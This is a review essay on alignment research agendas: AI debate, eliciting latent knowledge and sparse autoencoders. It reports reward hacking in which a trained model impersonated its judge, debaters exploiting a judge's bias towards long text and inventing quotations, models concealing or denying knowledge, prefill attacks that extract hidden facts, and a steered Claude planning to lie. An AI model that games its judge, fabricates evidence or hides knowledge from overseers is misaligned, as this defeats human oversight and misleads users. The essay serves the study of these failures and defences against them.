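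Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 80% of the time, whether or not he is right. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 20% of the time when he argues for the wrong one. If the researchers assign him each side equally often, the judge's accuracy averages 50%, however persuasive the consultant is. Michael and colleagues chose this arrangement to simulate the worst case of training on human feedback, where people can't tell true answers from false ones. It is a reasonable stress test, but it exaggerates the practical benefit of debate, since a real assistant is often right more than half the time.

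Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried a fairer baseline in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In their double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two sides don't respond to each other. On harder questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with double consultancy and 56.7% with a single consultant. On easier ones, the figures were 82.5%, 82.2% and 73.5%. Debate beat the single consultant by nine points on both sets, but most of that lead came from hearing both sides. Letting the debaters respond to each other added 3.7 points on the harder questions and 0.3 on the easier ones.

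### A test to run before the debate

By 2024, the open question was when debate helps a judge who can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for something false.

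They gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions when scoring judges, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution.

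| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge's checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
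| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The debater's advantage in solving problems did not predict how much debate helped. On the programming problems, the pair with the largest difference in ability gained nothing. Debate helped only where the judge checked the critic's objections and the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and after a critic spoke, the judge often just summarised what it had heard.

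A team considering debate could test for both conditions in advance. It would collect problems with known answers, ask the critic and the judge separately to mark proposed solutions as right or wrong, and compare their scores. It would then run a few debates and read them to see whether the judge checks anything. This costs far less than a training run. But Elasky and colleagues found the pattern in the same five pairs they used to support it, and they call it a hypothesis. A proper test would use the critic's lead over the judge to predict the results for new pairs before running the debates. The test also needs known answers, which are missing in the areas where people most want debate to work.

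In their experiments, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, which suggests that one independent critic may be enough for labelling answers. But this offers little support for the original idea that a long exchange lets a judge settle questions far beyond his own ability.

Human judges did somewhat better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers deliberately had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

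The percentages correspond to 38 correct judges out of 92 at the start and 53 at the end. Because the group started below chance, some of the rise may reflect an unlucky start. By a rough calculation, neither the final 57.6% nor its lead of about nine points over the consultancy group's final score would be statistically significant on its own. The evidence that people changed their minds in the right direction is stronger than the evidence that debate left them reliably informed.

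Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transfers to related questions. It may, but their study doesn't demonstrate this. Judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about another claim within the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after it (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), with p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests. The interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The researchers also note that accuracy was nearly the same as after a debate on the same claim, but the interval for this difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to establish that the two are alike.

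AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave the models no false beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though not by a statistically significant amount. So a developer who replaces human judges with models to save money can't assume that results from human judges will carry over.

### Training on the verdicts

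Most of these experiments tested debate as a way to reach a verdict, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They used the known correct answers only to measure the result. Such training risks reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task better.

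Without a critic, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The critic raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak because, without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and don't know when to stop training.

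The critic needed a word limit, however. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that without a restriction like this, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, although a further reply from the first debater partly offset the harm.

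These results are much closer to the original goal than anything available in 2020, and they support debate in one important respect. But they are limited to mathematics problems with a single correct answer, and a judge may find it easier to recognise a bad mathematical argument than a bad argument about policy or research strategy.

### Repairing the theory

Theorists meanwhile worked on the problem that Barnes and Christiano had left open. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced the computing power that an honest debater needs and showed that a fixed number of human judgements can be enough, however long the task. For example, a rater might read a few sentences of a long contract instead of all of it. But the debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check with enough time. This requirement avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up much of what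 made debate attractive, which was that a person could examine a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write down.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored this ability for some arguments. Alice breaks her claim into parts. Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then choose an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't find one, Bob wins.

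In the bridge example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are correct is about 37%, so the calculation doesn't establish that the bridge will hold. A lying Alice can't identify a step that deserves a better estimate, so she loses. But an honest Alice could lose too, because the difference between 99.9% and certainty is too small to argue about at any one step.

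The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. It rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. An honest Alice needs to find only one stable argument, but for some questions there may be none. According to a version dated July 2026, an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three later co-authors found and fixed the error.

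Those three and Brown-Cohen then improved on the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one part to examine further. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of those papers at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, one miscounted paper could overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

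The saving grows when each part has parts of its own. Three levels of 99 claims give about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If Alice says at every level that two thirds of the claims hold, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one on each attempt, so about 300 attempts would catch a lie 99% of the time. Honest play is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed good results only on average.

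Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but not how they reach them. Such protocols cannot handle highly sensitive arguments. To include more of these arguments, researchers would have to learn something about how people judge and build it into the rules.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge needs to read only a small part of a debate transcript. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which an AI proves its answer to the judge without an opponent.

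### From theorems to training runs

It is still unclear whether debate will work in practice. The theorems show that honest debaters win if both sides play well, but not that training will produce debaters who do. They also assume that the judge answers small questions correctly, though Kenton and colleagues saw models learn to exploit a judge's bias towards long text. Nobody has shown that stable arguments can answer the questions people most want to ask an advanced AI, such as whether a research plan is safe. Barnes and Christiano suspected that many important decisions have no stable arguments to support them.

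The experiments can't fill these gaps yet because they use much simpler formats than the theory does. Elasky and colleagues say that the analysis of obfuscated arguments doesn't apply directly to their short exchanges, so their positive results are not evidence that anyone has solved that problem.

As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the 2025 safety-case sketch requires debate to give developers a training signal they can trust. It also needs assumptions about convergence (whether training settles on the strategies in the theory), exploration (whether the model tries good strategies often enough to learn them) and obfuscated arguments. The 2026 experiments provide some evidence about the training signal in mathematics, code and logic, but much less about these assumptions.

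None of these studies reports that a developer has used debate to train a released model, so this kind of payoff is not established. The Google DeepMind work was a research experiment. Li and colleagues mention a method related to debate in large-scale training for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Whether that counts as adoption depends on how broadly the agenda is defined. As of October 2026, debate had not reached its founders' goal, but it had not stalled, since both the theory and the training results had moved towards that goal in the preceding few months.

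### What a reader in 2020 could have predicted

At the end of 2020, a careful reader could have predicted that debate would fail for some arguments whose individual steps a person can follow. Barnes and Christiano had also written that a judge could trust an argument if it was small enough to search, or robust enough to be correct "unless it has many flaws". The 2023 protocol relies on arguments that a debater can write out in full, and the stability condition of 2025 is a precise version of the robustness idea. Their objection was therefore more useful for predicting how debate would be repaired than for predicting whether the agenda would fail.

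The same reader could have expected debate to do best where judges lack evidence and debaters can't forge it. The digit experiment and the reading experiments of 2023 and 2024 all had this structure. The reader would have been wrong to expect gains of 30 points once the judge could see everything.

Much else was unpredictable. Nothing published by then showed when AI debaters would become good enough, or that a critic's lead over the judge might matter more than the debater's lead in solving problems. Researchers could perhaps have foreseen the need for something like a word limit, since dishonest human debaters had already exploited every loose rule they found. But nobody could have known that one so simple would keep training stable. A funder who closed the agenda over the obfuscated-arguments problem would have been right that the flaw was structural, but would have missed a partial solution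 that took nearly five years to appear.

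## Eliciting latent knowledge: no proposal survived, and the founders changed the question

Debate relies on a second AI to expose what the first one gets wrong or hides. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, looked for a way to get the truth directly from the first AI. ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault to explain the problem.

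The vault has a camera, robot arms and trap doors, and the AI can combine them in sequences that no person could follow, so the owner judges plans by their results. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the owner approves a plan if the forecast ends with a diamond on the pedestal. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera. The predictor may well have information about the screen, since it has to forecast the video, but the owner sees only the video. In the report's words, "some futures look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad".

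ARC wanted to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases where people know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator reports the information in the predictor's internal state, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly. They differ when the thief's screen fools the person watching, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

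Better training data doesn't solve the problem. If experts with AI assistants check the answers, the simulator can learn to predict what those experts would believe, and it will still be wrong wherever they are wrong.

### A contest with 197 entries

ARC worked on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a human simulator, and the builder tries again. ARC would stop when it had a strategy it couldn't break, or a counterexample that defeated every strategy it could think of.

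The builder might penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that imitating a whole person is more complex than reading off a fact. The breaker imagines a predictor so large, and with concepts so unlike ours, that translating them is more complex than imitating a person. The penalty then favours the reporter that imitates a person.

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to submit proposals. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived the counterexamples already published, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. It had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals, and these families made up about 90% of the entries.

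One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. An honest account of the world should help with such tasks, but a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Even with fixed wording, it could pass information through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

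Another idea was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. Suppose the thief puts up the screen faster in each of a series of burglaries, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would describe the last two burglaries in almost the same way, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" would reverse the meaning while barely changing the state.

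A third group of entrants wanted to start with a simple predictor, for which honest translation might be the easiest policy, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. ARC replied that the predictor might later acquire a completely new way of modelling the world. Learning to translate the new part could then be harder than simulating a person for that part alone.

ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but said that most explored approaches it had already considered. The largest prize it paid was $20,000. ARC had reserved $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. That no entry earned this prize is probably more informative to a funder than the lack of a full solution, which nobody should have expected in two months.

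### What a worst-case failure is worth

The contest could have produced very good news but hardly any bad news. A strategy that survived every attack would have been a remarkable result, but one that failed might still have worked on every model anyone was going to build, because a single strange but possible predictor was enough to reject it. ARC said that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". On its website, ARC also acknowledges that its method may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but says the method lets it consider many ideas quickly. The 197 entries also don't amount to 197 independent failures, because many of them shared an idea.

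In a comment on the results, Mark Xu, a co-author of the report, put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd". He thought nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not run into a fundamental obstacle. He also repeated ARC's hope of making significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

A reader objected that the worst-case standard was the mistake. Training data generally doesn't determine what a model has learned, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. The objection was public within weeks of the contest. ARC never showed that a worst-case solution was impossible, but it didn't find one either.

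### Experiments on real models

Other researchers asked whether they could extract knowledge from existing language models, the easier question that ARC had set aside. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations without labelled answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

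*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals?" The researchers answer the question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts and the average for all the "No" texts, so that the method can't simply detect the word. They then fit a linear probe that assigns a probability of being true to each version, p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No", and choose the probe that minimises

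(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time, which would add 0.25 to the loss. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the researchers used a prompt that made a model answer wrongly.

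However, a probe can get a perfect score on this formula without learning anything about truth. Suppose it assigns 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse for every other question. Both terms are then zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of the question. In one experiment, the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each text, and the probes tended to detect the word. When the text mentioned a character's opinion, the probes could track that opinion instead. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions and in effect treats the next most prominent one as knowledge.

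ARC's 2021 report already contained the basis for this criticism. A human simulator would also pass the test, because a person's beliefs are usually consistent under negation too. The report's worst-case argument, which had looked remote from practice, predicted a weakness that researchers found in ordinary models two years later.

Probes did better when researchers could train them on some correct answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. It then tried to read the right answer from the activations in the "Bob" cases, and scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between the model's false answers and its honest ones, and 75% on questions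 harder than those in the probe's training data.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can represent the right answer in a form a probe can read, even when it outputs something else. But the researchers had planted the mistakes and knew all the answers, and nothing in the setup rewarded the model for hiding information from a probe.

Later studies dealt with models that do keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word either by questioning the model or by examining its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, used three families of models. One family behaved as if it knew that the user was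 female but denied knowing this when asked. The best methods in every setting were prefill attacks, which require no access to the model's internals. The researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

The 2026 paper *Split Personality Training* takes another approach and trains a second persona inside the model that can report on what the first one knows.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which have learned facts about politically sensitive topics but have also learned to conceal them, instead of models with planted secrets. Prefill attacks again worked well, as did showing the models examples of honest answers and training them to be honest on other subjects. For lie detection, asking a language model to classify the answers came close to the best possible result, and probes did about as well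 with less compute.

In 2022 ARC told contestants that they would probably have to "open up the black box", yet simple questioning has often been enough in these experiments. The models may have been bad at hiding things, so it is too early to conclude that ARC was wrong. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a useful test needs a model with three properties. It should withhold an answer only when it thinks its overseer doesn't know it, resist attempts to extract the answer, and keep the knowledge instead of losing it in training. Their strongest model resists extraction much better than earlier ones. When the paper appeared in October 2026, nearly five years after ARC posed the problem, researchers were still building a test that resembled it.

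### From reporters to explanations

ARC had meanwhile moved towards more theory. The counterexamples all arose because a training signal based only on the reporter's answers can reward a good imitation of honesty. A better signal would depend on why the predictor expects to see a diamond. This first move followed from the failures in the builder-breaker game, and no experiment seems to have prompted it.

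ARC needed a way to write down such reasons, and in 2022 it published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which it called central to its approach to the original problem. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which give a good estimate without proving anything. For example, about 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. That estimate is too low, partly because n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Corrections for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raise it to about 1 in 145. Mathematicians trust such arguments, and when one fails they look for structure it left out. ARC hoped to explain the behaviour of neural networks in the same way, in a formal language that a computer could use even if no person could read the result.

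The main planned use for these explanations was mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinarily, the video shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If a thief puts up a screen, the video looks the same but the diamond no longer explains it, so the system raises an alarm. The system doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, which every reporter had failed to do. Mallen and colleagues tried a simpler statistical version on their quirky models, and it gave a "Bob" case a higher alarm score than an honest one about 95% of the time.

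The general version made much less progress. In June 2026 a researcher at ARC, speaking only for himself, wrote that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think his colleagues could either, though many were still optimistic.

ARC had also been working on low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model will do something very rare. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸, so you would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to see it once. If you know about the three conditions, you can estimate each one separately with about three million tests in total. ARC's first experimental paper, in 2024, tried this kind of estimate on small language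 models. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton said that methods that looked inside the model beat naive sampling, and that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

The next change, in 2025, was mainly to how ARC judged whether the work was succeeding. ARC had wanted good estimates but had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", as its *Competing with sampling* says. It then adopted random sampling as the benchmark, which estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. ARC conjectured that an estimate based on the network's structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing, given a suitable explanation no larger than roughly the network's size.

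Such an estimate must not depend on assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones already checked. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a structural argument suggests that its average output is 0. You check 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but ARC's method would put it at about 0.0001, because only 100 cases in a million have been confirmed. The estimate would move to 1 only if someone supplied a reason for the pattern. The method avoids extrapolating from the checked inputs because a deceptive model's behaviour on them is a bad guide to its behaviour on the rest.

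In this plan, ARC still designs for the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. Nobody could explain a network scrambled like that from its finished weights, so ARC wants to build the explanation during training, while the network's structure is forming.

### Good results on networks that have learned nothing

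In 2026 ARC beat its benchmark for one simple kind of neural network, multilayer perceptrons with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases it matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With a budget of N random tests, sampling is nearly useless for anything much rarer than 1 in N, but ARC's algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times lower than that to within 30%.

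ARC's estimation method often takes longer than sampling on actual hardware, because ARC hadn't optimised it for speed. A bigger limitation is that the result is for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. ARC compares it to the first step of a proof by induction. The other step is keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

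ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, gives an idea of how much harder larger networks are to understand. Some of its networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully understands one with 10 parameters, which handles lists of two numbers. ARC calculated from the network's weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, which is close to the measured rate. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers. It got stuck on the next one it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Leading language models have billions of parameters or more.

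### Matolcsi's critique and Christiano's reply

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In a 2025 critique, he put the chance that the plan's ambitious version would work at about 0%. He said his colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%.

Matolcsi's main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occur together in its training data, and an analysis of the network can only treat this as a fact about the world. But if the analysis is also allowed to treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as such a fact, it leaves unexplained the behavior ARC wanted to investigate. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts could be accepted without explanation.

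Matolcsi also did not see how ARC could decide what was worth explaining. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A method that searched for this missing explanation could use up its resources on physics and never get to the model's deception. ARC's work on finding the second-largest number avoided these difficulties because everything about that task has a mathematical explanation. He compared the agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York.

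An ARC researcher who replied at the time came to agree that no realistic application could avoid the question of unexplained facts. Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, writing that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For instance, its method should be able to predict from a chess program's structure how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a lot of games. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and these should preferably be simple. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for simpler facts that explain the good behavior.

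Christiano also thought ARC no longer needed to choose which behaviours to explain, because a single explanation about as large as the network should be enough to answer typical questions about it. He conceded that ARC still had to make a similar choice about which facts about the data to learn, and that it had not worked on this much. So he answered part of the objection by making the goal more ambitious. He described the new answers as bolder and easier to prove wrong, and welcomed this because ARC would succeed or fail sooner.

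### Christiano's return

Christiano had been working on AI for the US government, and in August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that he was rejoining ARC as executive director. He still spends some time advising the government, and the OpenAI Foundation later appointed him to its board. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's approach as a backup that might still work if they do.

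The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller ways it could help, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

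He also wrote that if ARC's approach fails, the team has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. This is weaker than a deadline, because failure could take longer to recognise and he didn't promise success by then.

ARC's plan leaves the vault problem for last. Christiano told a reader that ARC is currently trying to explain computations, where it can define precisely what it wants to know. It would then move to real-world observations, and finally to hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is present. For that last step he has some ideas but "far from a complete story". He suggested that ARC's tools could estimate the chance that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can arrange things so that an investigation finds nothing,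 which would be the thief's screen on a larger scale.

### A stall, or slow theory?

The agenda has stalled if the goal is still the one ARC set in 2021, a reporter that answers truthfully even in the worst case. Since the contest, ARC has published neither a strategy that survives its own counterexamples nor an argument that none exists, and it now treats the problem as something to solve after two other hard ones. A reader in 2022 had reason to expect this, because the contest had produced few ideas new to ARC and someone had publicly explained why the worst-case standard might be impossible to meet.

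However, the same reader could not have learned much about the later programme, because its central conjecture dates from 2025. By its own goals, that programme has gone from a vague ambition to an algorithm that does better than sampling on one kind of network. A few slow years of theory aren't decisive either, since debate researchers went nearly five years without even a partial solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. But the debate theorists were repairing the flaw critics had found, while ARC has been solving a different problem in the hope of coming back to the first one. Its success with random networks is therefore very weak evidence that anyone will get a truthful reporter.

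Xu's estimate of one in three in 2022 and Christiano's of one in ten in 2026 are for different goals, so they don't show that ARC became less hopeful. The 10% to 20% that Matolcsi remembers from ARC is close to Christiano's estimate, which suggests progress since then has not made insiders much more optimistic.

The programme's small size makes slow progress less surprising. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work on it full-time, far fewer than on sparse autoencoders. The programme would also be cheap to fund for another year while the evidence comes in.

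That evidence should be easier to judge than the 2022 contest. ARC has launched another public competition, in which entrants try to improve on its algorithms for random networks, so entries can be ranked by their error and the compute they use. The trained network with 432 parameters is a harder test. Christiano says that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that a method that could explain several networks trained for different tasks would extremely impress and surprise him, and give him hope for more realistic cases. The ARC researcher who wrote in June 2026 said that continued failure on simple examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag". People who disagree about the agenda have named similar tests before knowing the results, which nobody had done for the original problem in 2022.

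## Sparse autoencoders: readable features, weak results against simple methods

ARC hopes for explanations of neural networks that a computer can use even if no person could read them. Researchers who work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) want to split a model's activations into parts that a person can read separately. They had vivid demonstrations early on, but it took longer for anyone to check properly whether these parts were more useful than simpler tools.

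Neurons, the individual elements of a network's layers, are the natural parts to try first, but many of them make no sense on their own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. The patterns overlap, but the network still works because only a few concepts come up at a time. SAEs are meant to recover these patterns.

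### How an SAE works

An SAE has two layers. The first takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers, and computes a strength f for each unit in the dictionary, replacing any negative value with zero. The second multiplies each strength by that unit's direction, a fixed pattern of neuron activity, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both layers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

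The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many units at once, and λ sets its weight. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer units, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary has three units, with directions (1, 0) for Korean text, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for DNA sequences. The neurons have the values 3 and 4 on some passage. A strength of 3 for Korean and 4 for legal language reconstructs these values exactly. So does a strength of 5 for DNA alone, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the second.

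That answer is right if the passage is a DNA sequence but wrong if it is a Korean contract. Using the penalty amounts to guessing that the explanation with less total activity is the true one. The penalty also means that this kind of SAE tends to set its units' activity slightly too low. For example, reducing the DNA unit from 5 to 4.95 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4975.

In practice an SAE also has to find the directions, using up to billions of activations. People or language models then label each unit by looking at the texts that activate it most.

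### Why researchers hoped the units were real

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 units. The one the researchers studied most closely had 4,096, with units for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text, nutrition statements and many other things.

Two findings suggested that these units were the model's own concepts and not just a convenient summary. Earlier research had found directions with a clear meaning in many networks. Training SAEs on different models also produced largely the same units, which would be odd if the units were accidents of the method. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that the units had "some existence beyond individual models", though they took no position on whether models are really made of them.

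They had also tried an easier route, training a model so that few of its neurons were active at a time. The neurons still mixed concepts, and a toy example shows why. Suppose four topics are equally common, each with its own next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one topic, the model predicts that topic's word perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two topics, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the two-topic neuron, which is harder to read. This made it more attractive to separate a model's concepts after training.

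If the units were the model's own concepts, a safety researcher could in principle search the whole list for any that concerned deception, and watch or suppress them. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the research for general readers, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

### Up to 34 million units in Claude 3 Sonnet

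The engineering took less than eight months. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Its three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million units and were trained on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 units were active on a typical word or word fragment, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

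The best-known unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team fixed the unit's strength at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other units responded to errors in computer code, to flattery and to talk of biological weapons. When the team turned up a unit for secrecy, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user.

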